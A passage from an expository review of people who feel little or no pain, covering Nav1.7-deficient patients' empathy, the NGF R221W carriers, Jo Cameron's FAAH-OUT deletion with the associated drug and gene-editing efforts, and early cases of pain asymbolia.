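The patients rated other people's pain the same as the controls did for the imagined events, and were about as ready to see pain in a face. For the accident clips, their ratings were lower and more varied, and they were less upset. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents, but the controls showed no such link. As a group, the patients were no less empathetic than the controls.

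This is what one would expect of people who have learnt which events hurt but have no memory of pain. They could have learnt from other people that drilling a tooth is agony. Few people discuss how much it hurts to fall off a treadmill, so without a face or a cry to go by, the patients had to imagine it. *The Anatomy of Suffering* mentions that people with congenital insensitivity to pain have "blunted responses" to other people's pain, which is true of their responses to the accident clips but not to the faces.

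*The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) summarises a brain-scanning study that Danziger then did with Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron. Thirteen patients and thirteen controls looked at body parts being injured and at faces in pain. In both groups, the insula and the middle part of the cingulate cortex became active. These regions belong to the pain matrix, yet they responded in the patients, who had never felt pain and whom nobody was touching. Danziger's team suggested that the activity reflects how upsetting the scenes are.

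The groups did differ in other ways. In the controls, but not the patients, more activity in the insula and cingulate cortex went with greater bodily arousal. Among the patients only, those with higher empathy scores had more activity in midline brain regions that help people take someone else's point of view. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, names the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, as one of these regions. The patients may have worked out what the injured person was going through, perhaps by drawing on their own experience of grief or rejection, while the controls had a more bodily reaction.

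*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises another possibility, that a brain which develops without pain uses these regions differently. This would also make the scans by Salomons and colleagues harder to interpret, because the same activity in the insula might not serve the same function in the patients as in people who feel pain. Neither of Danziger's studies shows that the patients could feel pain themselves, since a person can know what hurts others without feeling pain.

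### A woman who reported pain after childbirth

*Case Report* (Wheeler, Lee and colleagues, 2015) describes a woman whose case is better evidence about the capacity for pain. Doctors diagnosed her and her older sister with congenital insensitivity to pain when she was seven. Eighteen years later, genetic tests found a damaging mutation in each copy of her SCN9A gene. As a child she burnt herself, broke bones and injured her tongue and the surfaces of her eyes.

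In her early thirties she went into labour, which was painless and ended in a Caesarean section. Her pelvis broke in several places, probably during the labour, but nobody noticed for two months, and she kept walking on it. By then both legs were weak and she had lost her ankle reflexes. Scans showed a large collection of clotted blood that reached into the spinal canal and pressed on a nerve root serving her right leg.

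Four months after the birth, she complained of constant buzzing and electric shocks in both legs, and a vice-like squeezing in her pelvis when she walked. Wheeler and colleagues diagnosed neuropathic pain, which is caused by damage to the nervous system. Gabapentin, a drug for this kind of pain, did not help, and she still had the symptoms six years after the birth.

Compared with tests from four years before the injury, the lightest touch she could feel had risen from 0.04 to 0.65 grams on her right foot and from 0.02 to 0.99 grams on her left. She had clearly suffered nerve damage, but loss of feeling is not pain, and most of her symptoms, such as numbness and tingling, can be painless. She never reported the burning or stabbing that many people with neuropathic pain describe.

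Wheeler and colleagues argue that she was nonetheless in pain. She said that her hip and pelvis "hurt" and that she "suffers" if she walks too far, and she rated the pain between 0 and 4 out of 10. She also sought help at a pain clinic, which people do not usually do for a neutral sensation. Her experience therefore seems to meet the IASP's definition of pain.

### Did her brain produce pain?

If she was in pain, her brain could produce pain after about 30 years with almost none of the usual input. This would count against Moseley's suggestion about early learning, and would also mean that congenital insensitivity had left her capacity for pain intact.

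The signals could have reached her brain without Nav1.7. A damaged nerve can fire without any stimulus to the skin, and other sodium channels might carry the pulses. Results from mice are mixed. Wheeler and colleagues cite an experiment in which neuropathic pain developed normally in mice lacking both Nav1.7 and Nav1.8. But *Analgesia linked to Nav1.7 loss of function requires µ- and δ-opioid receptors* reports that removing Nav1.7 from all sensory nerve cells and from sympathetic nerve cells, which help control the blood vessels and organs, generally abolishes neuropathic pain, though one exception is the pain from cold that the cancer drug oxaliplatin causes. So at least some pain from nerve damage can occur in animals without the channel.

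Her Nav1.7 channels might also have worked slightly. This seems unlikely, because *Painful and painless mutations of SCN9A and SCN11A voltage-gated sodium channels* lists both of her mutations among those that cause complete insensitivity to pain. But Wheeler and colleagues did not measure the current through her channels, and one of her mutations cuts the protein off much later than the three that Cox and colleagues tested. Even if a few channels worked, they had not made her burns or broken bones hurt, and they would not explain why her symptoms began after the injury. But if they had been sending faint signals to her brain since childhood, they might explain how it had learnt pain.

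A more serious doubt is whether she meant the same thing by "pain" as other people do. In tests of her feet four years before the injury, she called some temperatures "painfully hot" and "painfully cold" (48°C and 14.5°C on the right foot). Either she could already feel some pain, and so had not been free of it all her life, or she was using "painful" for a strong sensation that did not hurt. If the latter, she may have used the word the same way after the birth.

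In the tests after the birth, she reported pain in her right foot at milder temperatures than warmth or coolness. On average, she called the foot "painfully hot" at 46.6°C but "warm" only at 48.7°C, and "painfully cold" at 20.6°C but "cool" only at 20.0°C. She may have been guessing which label to use. But the clot also pressed on the nerve root on that side, and a damaged nerve might produce an unpleasant feeling before a person can tell whether the stimulus is hot or cold.

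After the injury she began to describe other pains, including headaches that paracetamol relieved, the "sting of a graze" and, after the pregnancy, period pains and stomach cramps. A trapped nerve in the lower back does not cause headaches, so perhaps she had always had some of these feelings and only now had a reason to call them pain. That would weaken the evidence that the injury gave her a new experience, but it would not show that the feelings were painless. Her visits to the clinic are stronger evidence, because they show that she disliked the squeezing and buzzing enough to seek treatment, whatever she called them.

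*Tension type headache as unique pain* (2009), a blog's copy of a medical abstract, describes a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain who felt no pain except tension headaches. The abstract links the case to the idea that grief and physical pain share brain mechanisms, which might explain why some people feel physically hurt after losing someone they love. If so, the brain may be able to produce pain without a signal from an injury, even in someone who has never felt pain from an injury. But some nerve fibres in the patient's head may have worked, and one case is not enough evidence to be sure.

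The woman to whom Minett and colleagues gave naloxone made a remark about leg pain that supports the same conclusion. None of these cases is conclusive, but at least some people with congenital insensitivity probably lack only the input. It is unclear whether this is true of the man with the tingling, on whom naloxone had no effect.

In their naloxone experiment, Minett and colleagues used a single scale that could not distinguish mild pain from strong heat. Repeating the experiment with separate ratings for sensation and pain, as Salomons and colleagues used, would help. A third rating, for unpleasantness, would show whether the drug lets people feel something they mind or only something they notice.

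## Swedish families who feel pain but have little urge to escape it

Some families in northern Sweden carry a mutation that reduces the number of pain fibres. People who inherit two copies lose much of their sense of deep pain. People with one copy start to feel pain from heat at about the same temperature as anyone else, but report a weaker urge to get away from it. If they find the pain just as unpleasant as other people do, then unpleasantness and the urge to escape can occur separately. Studying people born without Nav1.7 could not show this, because they feel neither.

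### One copy or two

The mutation, R221W (R100W in papers that number the protein differently), is in the gene for nerve growth factor, a protein that young nociceptors need to stay alive. Cells make the active protein by cutting down a longer precursor, and Capsoni, Covaceuszach and colleagues (2011) report in *Taking Pain Out of NGF* that the mutation reduces this cutting. Nerve growth factor also makes an adult's nociceptors more sensitive, and the mutant protein seems to be worse at this than at keeping nerve cells alive. Carriers may therefore have fewer nociceptors, less sensitive ones, or both.

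*A mutation in the nerve growth factor beta gene (NGFB) causes loss of pain perception* (2004) traced the condition in one large family to this mutation. Affected members had trouble sensing deep pain and temperature but had normal mental abilities, unlike many people with NTRK1 mutations.

One-copy carriers are harder to spot, so researchers look for them through family trees and DNA tests. Tamasauskas, Perini and colleagues studied eleven carriers with an average age of 36 in *White matter differences in motor and affective-motivational networks of pain-indifferent carriers* (2026). Their reflexes and mental abilities were normal, but some had early joint damage, signs of carpal tunnel syndrome or painless fractures. Carriers who seem well can develop joint symptoms decades later.

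*Rare human nerve growth factor-β mutation reveals relationship between C-afferent density* (Perini, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2016) measured how many C fibres carriers have in the cornea, the clear front of the eye, where a microscope can show these fibres without a biopsy. The study compared 19 carriers, three of whom had two copies of the mutation, with 19 healthy people of similar age. Those three had clearly fewer fibres than normal. Carriers with one copy vary, and some have as many fibres as people without the mutation.

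The participants also rated, in a questionnaire, how painful they would find various situations. People with fewer fibres gave lower ratings. The three people with two copies may account for much of this link, but the one-copy carriers also gave lower ratings than the controls, although they were just as good at telling which situations would hurt. This suggests that one-copy carriers feel less pain as well as less urge to escape it. The evidence is indirect, because people were rating imagined pain, and someone who seldom reacts to pain might remember it as milder than it was.

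### Pain thresholds and the urge to escape

In laboratory tests with real heat, however, one-copy carriers had normal pain thresholds. Umeå University infers in its description of the research that even a few fibres are enough simply to detect heat. In a typical threshold test, a small plate on the skin starts at 32°C and warms until the person presses a button to say that it hurts. If the plate warms by one degree a second, each second of hesitation adds a degree to the measured threshold. The carriers therefore cannot have been much slower than the controls to notice the pain and press the button.

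Two people who both start to hurt at 45°C, and so have the same pain threshold, might feel very different amounts of pain at 48°C. So researchers also gave carriers heat above their thresholds and asked how strongly they felt an urge to move away. According to Tamasauskas and colleagues, the carriers' urge was weaker and slower to arise than the controls'. They credit this finding to the 2016 study, but its abstract describes only the fibre counts, the questionnaire and a score for nerve damage.

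In *Mutation Carriers with Reduced C-Afferent Density Reveal Cortical Dynamics of Pain-Action Relationship*, Perini, Ceko and colleagues (2020) studied what happens in the brain between pain and the response to it. They scanned one-copy carriers and matched controls while a device delivered painful or harmless heat. During the heat, participants sometimes had to press a button and sometimes had to refrain. This design separates the brain's response to pain from its response to having to act.

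The carriers made more mistakes, even though their thresholds were normal. Activity in the front part of the insula varied with how well people did the task, and it was stronger when painful heat called for a button press than when it did not. The middle part of the anterior cingulate cortex was active whenever people pressed the button, whether or not the heat hurt. The stronger the urge people reported, the more closely activity in these two regions rose and fell together. The two regions may help turn pain into action, although a correlation cannot show that they produce the urge.

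It is less clear how the carriers' brains differ. According to the abstract of the 2020 study, they had more activity than the controls in the primary sensorimotor cortex, which processes touch and sends commands for movement, but not in the insula or the cingulate cortex. Perini and colleagues suggest that the extra activity compensates for something. Tamasauskas and colleagues describe the same study as finding too little activity in the insula and cingulate cortex, which is a stronger claim. They also mention carriers using the motor cortex less, which is hard to reconcile with the extra sensorimotor activity.

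According to Tamasauskas and colleagues, brain activity related to the carriers' urge to move did not appear until two to three seconds after the heat began. The slowness of C fibres cannot by itself explain a delay that long. But signals from these fibres have to add up before they hurt, which may take longer with fewer fibres. In that case the carriers' pain would build up slowly, and the urge to move would follow it as quickly as it does in anyone else. Their normal thresholds are only weak evidence against this, because a plate that warms gradually gives the signals plenty of time to add up.

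### Wiring in the brainstem and cingulate cortex

Tamasauskas and colleagues then used diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, to look for differences in the connections between brain regions. They compared their eleven carriers with eleven people of similar age, sex and education.

The carriers' nerve fibres appeared less dense in the midbrain and pons, two parts of the brainstem. Most of the affected tracts help produce or coordinate movement, including the corticospinal tract, which carries commands from the cortex to the spinal cord, and tracts that connect the brainstem to the cerebellum. The team found no difference in the spinothalamic tract, the main route by which pain and temperature signals reach the thalamus. They also mapped the connections among nine regions involved in pain. The carriers' left anterior cingulate cortex had fewer links to the other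 eight and lay on fewer of the shortest routes between them.

They conclude that the condition is "motor under-reactivity rather than sensory insensitivity". On this view, the pain signal reaches the brain well enough, but the brain then fails to prompt the person to act.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The team had predicted damage to both the corticospinal and the spinothalamic tracts, and a better-connected cingulate cortex. Of the two tracts, they found damage only to the corticospinal, and the cingulate cortex was less connected, so they arrived at much of their explanation after seeing the results. Their method could also easily have missed damage to the spinothalamic tract, which carries pain signals, because the atlas they used to name the tracts has no label for it. In the upper brainstem, it runs beside the medial lemniscus, which carries information about touch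 and limb position and was among the tracts where the carriers had less dense fibres.

The study was also small, and small studies tend to overestimate the effects they find. The groups differed by almost two standard deviations, a very large difference, in the number of links to the left cingulate cortex. The carriers also had a stronger link between the right thalamus and the right cingulate cortex, which the team interprets as possible compensation. In one of the two analyses that found this stronger link, it was significant at only one of the four cut-offs the team tried. The team acknowledges that the sample was small and that the scans were less detailed than the method ideally requires.

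Even if the differences are real, they may not cause the weaker urge. The study compared the two groups but did not test whether carriers with thinner tracts felt less urge to escape. Tamasauskas and colleagues suggest that the brainstem developed differently because fewer pain signals reached it. Years of moving differently on damaged joints might also have changed the motor tracts.

In any case, thinner motor tracts would be an odd explanation for a weaker urge. They might make someone slow to pull a hand away, but that person could still badly want to get away. They would also be expected to slow responses to a flash of light or a tap on the arm, not only to pain. The difference in the cingulate cortex is more relevant, since activity there was linked to the reported urge in the earlier scans.

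### Gentle stroking

The mutation also affects the experience of gentle touch, which involves no escape. Hairy skin contains a type of C fibre that responds best to gentle stroking at about 1 to 10 centimetres per second, a speed most people find pleasant. Carriers of the R221W mutation probably have fewer of these fibres, while their faster-conducting touch fibres are intact.

*Tactile C fibers and their contributions to pleasant sensations* describes a 2011 experiment in which India Morrison and colleagues stroked the skin of ten carriers at different speeds. The carriers found slow stroking less pleasant than the controls did, and speed affected their ratings differently.

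People without Nav1.7 show something similar. In an experiment reported in *Nav1.7 is required for normal C-low threshold mechanoreceptor function*, eight healthy people preferred a brush moving at 3 centimetres per second to one moving at 30. Three people without Nav1.7 could tell the strokes apart, since they also found the fast one more intense, but they did not prefer the slow one.

Other evidence suggests that C fibres are only part of the explanation. Surgeons sometimes cut the spinothalamic tract on one side to relieve severe cancer pain, and researchers had thought that this tract carried all C-fibre sensations. *Spinal signalling of C-fiber mediated pleasant touch in humans* reports that after the operation, patients found touch on the affected side less intense but just as pleasant. *Aβ-CT Affective Touch* (Case, Madian and colleagues, 2023) found that the pleasantness of stroking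 and deep pressure also depends on A fibres. However, the surgical patients had felt touch normally for most of their lives and may have kept a learnt liking for it, whereas the carriers grew up with fewer C fibres.

The touch results are evidence against the idea that the mutation mainly affects movement, because people don't have to move to enjoy being stroked. If having fewer C fibres makes stroking less pleasant, it could also make a burn less unpleasant, which could help explain the weaker urge to escape. The comparison is imperfect because different C fibres respond to stroking and to burns, but the mutation affects both kinds.

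### Less unpleasant, or only less urgent?

Ratings of unpleasantness would help decide between these explanations. There are none in the abstracts of the 2016 and 2020 studies, and Tamasauskas and colleagues cite none. They call the cingulate cortex an "affective-motivational" hub, a term much like the combined one that Casey and Lorenz regretted. A weaker response in such a hub could mean less unpleasantness, less urge to escape the pain, or both.

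A study could give carriers and controls the same painful heat and ask them to rate its strength, its unpleasantness and their urge to escape. If the carriers differed only in having a weaker urge to escape, that would be good evidence that pain can feel just as bad but be less motivating. If they also found the heat less unpleasant, they would just have milder pain.

The second result seems more likely. One-copy carriers expect less pain from injuries, and some have broken bones without feeling pain. Carriers also find gentle touch less pleasant. A painless fracture is a failure of sensation, which a weak urge to escape cannot explain. The normal thresholds do not contradict this, because they were measured with heat on the skin, whereas the Swedish family with the mutation had mainly lost deep pain.

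Experiments on mice give some support to the other view. Mice with one copy of the mutation reacted normally to an electric shock to the feet, but they froze less than other mice when they later heard the tone that had come before it. They were as afraid of a predator as other mice were. The five-year-old girl described by Landrieu and colleagues also reacted at first, pulling away from a pinprick, but became indifferent when it continued. Mice cannot rate unpleasantness, however, so these mice may have found the shock as unpleasant as others did but learned less from it.

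The carriers show that detecting pain differs from feeling an urge to escape it, at least in degree. Heat starts to hurt them at the usual temperature, but they feel less need to get away from it. They still feel some urge, so they are a milder case than patients who stop minding pain after brain damage.

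## Jo Cameron, who feels little pain and little distress

In 2013, a 66-year-old woman in Inverness told her anaesthetist, Devjit Srivastava, that she did not feel pain or take painkillers. She was about to have a trapeziectomy, an operation that removes a small bone at the base of the thumb and usually hurts badly afterwards. Bree (2019) reports in *Wow, That's FAAH-OUT* that Srivastava took no risks and gave her the normal drugs. The next day he found that she had reported no pain and had taken only a gram of paracetamol, after some persuasion.

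The woman was Jo Cameron, a former teacher. The Swedish carriers feel less urge to escape pain, but Cameron seems to lack most of the pain itself, along with much of the anxiety and sadness that other people feel.

### Painless operations and unnoticed burns

*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her medical history. An injection numbed her arm for the thumb operation, but her pain score stayed at 0 out of 10 after the injection wore off. When she had a hip replaced at 65, she scored 0 at every check except one, when she scored 1. Arthritis had badly damaged both joints, but she said neither had hurt.

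Srivastava still suspected that she just had a high pain threshold. In 2018 she needed a similar operation on her other hand, and this time he gave her drugs to keep her unconscious but no painkillers before, during or after surgery. She again scored 0 for pain throughout, which convinced him otherwise.

Cameron also told the researchers about a broken wrist and many cuts and burns, none of them painful. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled it. (People without Nav1.7 cannot smell, so they would miss that sign too.) Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a brief "pleasant glow" in the mouth. In laboratory tests, her hands and feet were less sensitive than normal to painful heat. She said that her wounds healed quickly and left little or no scar, although the examiners found multiple scars on her arms and the backs of her hands.

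At 70 she filled in standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression and scored zero on both, the lowest possible result. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also reported forgetting words mid-sentence and losing track of her keys.

Astral Codex Ten's *Profile*, a 2024 blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes how Cameron reacted when her first husband, who had bipolar disorder, took his own life. She went back to work the day after the funeral and reasoned that she could no longer help him but could help everyone else. She does have other strong feelings. She cries at sad films and goes to protests, and she was known for her kindness to difficult pupils.

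### Two changes that weaken one enzyme

The body makes a fatty molecule called anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Many of these receptors are on the endings of nerve cells, where they can reduce the release of the chemicals that carry signals to the next cell. An enzyme called fatty acid amide hydrolase, or FAAH, breaks anandamide down, so anandamide builds up when FAAH works poorly.

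Cameron has two genetic changes that affect this enzyme. One is a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active. About a quarter of all copies of the gene in the population have this variant. The other is a rare deletion of about 8,000 letters of DNA, starting nearly 5,000 letters beyond the end of the gene. It removes the beginning of FAAH-OUT, a stretch of DNA that resembles the FAAH gene but does not seem to code for a protein. Habib and colleagues first looked for mutations in the parts of her DNA that code for proteins and found no likely cause. They found the deletion only when they searched all her chromosomes for missing or repeated stretches.

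Cameron's mother and daughter feel pain normally and do not have the deletion. Her son has the deletion but not the common variant, and says he is somewhat insensitive to pain. The two sites are so close on the chromosome that a parent almost always passes them on together. Since her son inherited one change without the other, Cameron probably has the deletion on one copy of the chromosome and the variant on the other, which would leave her without a fully working copy of FAAH.

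Her blood tests support this explanation. Her blood contained 2.0 picomoles of anandamide per millilitre, about 70% more than the average of 1.2 in four other people. Two related molecules that FAAH also breaks down were at roughly three times the normal level. A fourth molecule, 2-AG, also acts on the cannabis receptors, but a different enzyme breaks down most of it. Her level of 2-AG was almost normal, so the problem seems to lie with FAAH.

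### What the deletion does in cells

The deletion lies outside the FAAH gene, so it was unclear how it could weaken the enzyme. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) cut the same stretch of DNA from one copy of the chromosome in human kidney cells. The cells then made about half the usual amount of FAAH RNA, the working copy of the gene that a cell uses to build the enzyme.

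The experiments suggest two reasons why the deletion makes FAAH less active. Cells normally copy FAAH-OUT into an RNA molecule that stays in the nucleus. This seems to keep chemical tags called methyl groups off the DNA that switches FAAH on. In cells with the deletion, the tagged share of this DNA rose from about 40% to 65%, and such tagging tends to silence a gene. The deletion also removes an enhancer, a short piece of DNA that boosts FAAH activity. When the team made FAAH-OUT more than twice as active in cells without the deletion, FAAH activity rose by about 60%.

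The team then grew skin cells from Cameron and four healthy women. In Cameron's cells, 797 genes were at least twice as active as in the other women's, and 348 were less than half as active. The gene for BDNF, a growth factor that researchers have linked to mood and the action of antidepressants, was ten times as active. Another gene, ACKR3, was about one-eleventh as active. Its protein traps the body's natural opioids, so having less of it could leave more opioids to dull pain. Mikaeili and colleagues suggest that these changes help explain her good mood and lack of pain.

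This is weak evidence about her brain, because the cells came from skin and any one woman's cells will differ from four other women's in many ways unrelated to FAAH. More direct tests found much smaller effects. A drug that blocks FAAH raised BDNF by about 25% in part of the mouse brain, and silencing FAAH in kidney cells reduced ACKR3 by about 40%. The idea about opioids would be easy to test by giving Cameron naloxone, as Minett and colleagues did with the woman who lacked Nav1.7.

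### One control for all unpleasantness?

People without Nav1.7 feel no pain but can still be frightened or grieve, because their missing channel matters mainly in sensory nerves. FAAH is active in many more places. Mikaeili and colleagues list sensory nerve cells, the thalamus, the amygdala (which is important for fear), and a brainstem region that adjusts pain signals. A less active FAAH enzyme could therefore reduce both pain and fear, and perhaps other kinds of unpleasantness.

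Some evidence for this comes from people who have only the common variant. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* reports that, among more than 900 women having surgery for breast cancer, those with two copies of the variant were less sensitive to painful cold. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* (Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with the variant tend to be less anxious and to unlearn fears more easily. But these findings come from different studies, so they do not show that the same people feel less pain and are less anxious.

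Even if anandamide reduces both pain and anxiety, it could act on a separate circuit for each, so the brain need not have a single control for unpleasantness. Alcohol similarly makes people both unsteady and less shy, but this doesn't show that balance and shyness depend on the same mechanism.

Cameron's reaction to morphine also counts against a single control for all unpleasantness. One dose after her hip operation caused severe nausea and two days of vomiting. Habib and colleagues do not say how much she minded it. If she minded it as much as anyone else would, her condition spares her only some kinds of unpleasantness, and Alexander's claim that she appears "incapable of any form of suffering" is too strong.

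It is also unclear which step in producing pain fails when she burns herself. The Far Out Initiative's *An Update* (2026), a page by a company that hoped to reproduce her condition, includes an earlier claim that her pain-sensing nerves work but her brain does not make the signals unpleasant. That would explain why chillies, which excite nociceptors, felt pleasant to her. But if she felt burns and did not mind them, she would not need to smell them to notice them. She seems to have less of both the sensation and the unpleasantness, so her case does not show that the two can occur separately.

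### Reasons for doubt

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought that Cameron was "probably wrong and/or lying". That is hard to believe about her pain, because she had two hand operations and few people could hide pain after surgery without painkillers. Her lifelong freedom from anxiety is less certain, because the evidence is mostly her own memory. The questionnaires cover only the previous two weeks, and many people with ordinary emotional lives would score zero after two good weeks.

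The genetic explanation is also uncertain, because it comes from one family. Habib and colleagues found a similar deletion in one Colombian man among about 2,500 people in a public DNA database. If the deletion is that common in Britain, and a quarter of those who have it also have the variant on their other chromosome, about 7,000 people there should be like Cameron. This estimate is weak because it is based on one man, but if it is even roughly right, doctors should have come across more people like her.

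Other people may have Cameron's condition. James Cox, one of the senior researchers, told Bree in 2019 that more than 80 people with very similar symptoms had come forward since the case became public. But four years later, Cameron was the only patient in the study by Mikaeili and colleagues. Alexander also reports that a Twitter user searched UK Biobank, a large health database, and found a few people who had both genetic changes but no unusual resistance to pain. This result is informal and second-hand, and a health database might not record painless burns. If it holds up, the two changes are not enough to cause her condition.

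Studies of mice also suggest that something else contributes. *Evaluating Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase as a Suitable Target for Sleep Promotion* notes that mice with no FAAH have about 15 times the normal level of anandamide. Mikaeili and colleagues point out that such mice feel less pain than normal mice but still feel some. Cameron still has some FAAH, yet she seems to feel less pain than they do.

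### Drugs that block FAAH

Low FAAH activity does not seem to be enough to stop pain. Pfizer's PF-04457845 blocks the enzyme almost completely in people, according to *Circuit‐Selective FAAH Inhibition Suppresses Experimental Absence Seizures*. The Far Out Initiative puts the resulting rise in anandamide at about tenfold, far more than the 70% difference in Cameron's blood. Yet the drug did not relieve the pain of knee arthritis, which is particularly surprising because Cameron's severe arthritis did not hurt her.

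Other drugs of this kind have done no better. *The endocannabinoid system as a putative target* lists failed trials for nerve pain, bladder pain and depression in older people. In a trial that Couttas and colleagues describe, 153 people with depression and anxiety took either the drug or a placebo, and depression scores fell by 5.2 points with the drug and 5.0 with the placebo. Two trials for post-traumatic stress disorder also found no benefit. In a trial on autism, one measure of anxiety improved slightly more with the drug than with the placebo, but it was one of several secondary measures and the difference was barely significant.

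A different FAAH drug, BIA 10-2474, killed one volunteer in 2016 and put five others in hospital. *What we have learned about the endocannabinoid system in developmental psychopathology* attributes the harm to the drug's effects on other targets in the body, so these cases do not show that blocking FAAH is dangerous in itself.

FAAH may still contribute to Cameron's condition despite the trial results. She has had low FAAH activity since before birth, whereas the volunteers took a drug for weeks as adults. The anandamide level in her brain might also be higher than her blood level suggests. *Characterization of a Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase (FAAH) in Hirudo verbana*, a study of leeches, offers another possible explanation for the results. Anandamide weakens some of the connections that carry nociceptive signals but strengthens others that can add to them, so the effects of a general increase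 might partly cancel out. But the trials show that raising anandamide in adults does not reproduce her condition.

### Plans to copy her genes

Some researchers want to use her case to treat people in pain. A patent text, *Gene therapy of the FAAH pseudogene*, proposes giving them DNA or RNA molecules that act against FAAH. Habib and colleagues suggest targeting FAAH-OUT, which they hope will work better than the failed drugs.

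Michael Sparks had a much larger aim when he founded the Far Out Initiative in 2023. He was working with the philosopher David Pearce, who argues that suffering has biological causes and needs a biological solution. Pearce thinks ending poverty and disease would still leave people able to suffer, and would do nothing for animals. Pearce (2026) counts the discovery of Cameron among the milestones towards ending suffering.

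The company planned to edit the genes of farm animals so that they would suffer less, and to sell their meat in place of ordinary meat. According to Alexander, it expected farms to want these animals because they would bring good publicity, be healthier and perhaps produce tastier meat. The edit would need no genes from other species, which the company thought would make the meat easier to sell in countries such as Britain. For people, it planned a reversible treatment using minicircles, small rings of DNA, at a clinic on a Caribbean island. Wealthy customers would pay first and help fund the rest.

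In April 2024, the company paused its plan for humans because minicircles enter cells poorly and would be hard to get into the brain. It began looking for other people with unusual resistance to suffering. In May 2026 it abandoned the programme, citing the delivery problem, the failed drug trials and the UK Biobank result. It also argued that no treatment in adulthood could copy a brain that had developed with low FAAH activity. It now proposes to use ultrasound to adjust particular brain circuits, an approach that does not depend on Cameron's genes.

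The company added that its old plan would have sedated people instead of helping them flourish. That might be true of a drug that dulls all emotion, but it describes Cameron poorly, since she has worked, married twice and raised two children.

The argument about development does not rule out editing animal embryos, because the animals would have the change from the start. The doubts about whether her two mutations are enough would still apply. Breeding could also be a problem, since the mouse study that reported the 15-fold rise in anandamide cites evidence that losing FAAH can disrupt early pregnancy and contribute to premature birth.

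Others worry about how people would treat such animals. Faunalytics' *Pain, Animal Research, And Genetic (Dis)Enhancement* summarises a paper on editing laboratory animals to feel less pain. Critics fear that this would make harmful experiments too easy to justify, but the paper argues that the chance to improve animals' welfare now is worth the risk. Farm owners might also use the edit as an excuse for worse conditions, which would be especially bad if the animals turned out to suffer as much as before.

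## Patients who report pain but do not mind it

Unlike Jo Cameron, who often fails to notice a burn until she smells it, a few people with brain damage say that a burn hurts but don't move their hand away. Doctors call this pain asymbolia. These patients felt pain normally for decades before they fell ill, so they learnt the word "pain" the same way as everyone else. If they describe their experience accurately, a person can have the sensation of pain without finding it unpleasant.

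### Anna H.

Anna H. was a healthy 73-year-old who still worked as a shop assistant in Vienna. In August 1927, her speech and behaviour suddenly changed, and a doctor who suspected a stroke sent her to the university's psychiatric clinic. *Die Schmerzasymbolie* (Jahn and Steinberg, 2020) retells her case from papers by the psychiatrist Paul Schilder and his student Erwin Stengel, who first described pain asymbolia in 1928.

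She had difficulty with language (aphasia) and with deliberate movements (apraxia), both common after a stroke, but her response to pain was much stranger. The examiners pricked, hit and pinched her all over, including her face and tongue. They poured cold water over her limbs, held a flame to her finger, whistled shrilly beside her ear and burned magnesium wire in front of her eyes. Sometimes she stayed completely calm, and sometimes she pulled back slightly or rubbed the spot as if it itched. The strongest stimuli made her arm or leg twitch, but she never turned away or tried to leave.

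She clearly noticed what the examiners were doing. Once, she lifted her skirt, showed them a place on her thigh that they had already pricked, and told them they could go ahead. When they asked whether something hurt, she said yes. She once told them, "Thank you, that was quite good, it hurt me so much!" She stayed friendly when they threatened her with a knife and a hammer. She also injured herself with a needle and tweezers, apparently out of curiosity.

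Schilder and Stengel doubted that she had lost feeling, because a stroke usually dulls feeling on one side of the body and she was indifferent to pain on both. They also ruled out inattention, since she did not mind the needle even when she held it herself. They concluded that she perceived the stimulus but that her brain did not build a full experience of pain from it.

Her pupils and heart rate did not react as they would in normal pain, but her face sometimes did. Some of the stimuli may therefore have been briefly unpleasant.

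She died of heart failure three months after the stroke. The autopsy found an older area of damage in her left frontal lobe and another in her left parietal lobe, and Schilder and Stengel thought the parietal damage was responsible. By 1930 they had collected eleven cases, caused by strokes, bleeding, tumours, syphilis and head injuries. One woman of 44 complained of pain when they pricked her finger, but she smiled and offered them her other fingers. Schilder and Stengel wondered whether such patients have mixed feelings about pain or even find it pleasant.

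### Six patients with damage to the insula

*Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) used stricter criteria, which six patients met. They had to be alert and cooperative, have no dementia, confusion or psychiatric history, and be able to perceive pain, but show little or no reaction to painful stimuli anywhere on the body.

*Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) describes how examiners tested the six patients with heat, pinpricks, pinches and heavy pressure, and squeezed their calves and Achilles tendons. None of the patients pulled away, grimaced or became angry with the examiners, and some laughed. The Swedish carriers feel less urge than other people to escape pain, but these patients seemed to feel none. Their hearts still beat faster and they still sweated, so the signals were reaching at least some of the systems that prepare the body for danger.

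The patients also reacted little when the examiners pretended to slap and punch them and moved needles towards their eyes. Five of the six ignored spoken threats too. The patients seemed unable to learn to protect themselves, and some suffered serious injuries outside the laboratory.

Three of the patients took part in a test with electric currents of increasing strength. On average, they first called the current painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. This difference was not statistically significant, although a test of eight people could easily miss a real difference. The patients differed much more in how much pain they would tolerate. The gap between the weakest current they called painful and the strongest they would tolerate was more than seven times as wide as in the healthy group.

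The damage was in the left half of the brain in four patients and in the right half in two. Its size varied, but it always included the insula, a region of cortex in a deep fold at the side of the brain. Bergeron, Obaid and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, note that one patient had damage only in a small area of the back of the insula and the cortex just above it. They take this as strong evidence that damage there is enough to cause asymbolia.

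### Cutting sensation off from emotion

Nineteenth-century neurologists used "asymbolia" for a failure to connect words or other signs with their meaning (Klein and Duval, 2023, *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*). Schilder and Stengel thought pain could lose its meaning in a similar way.

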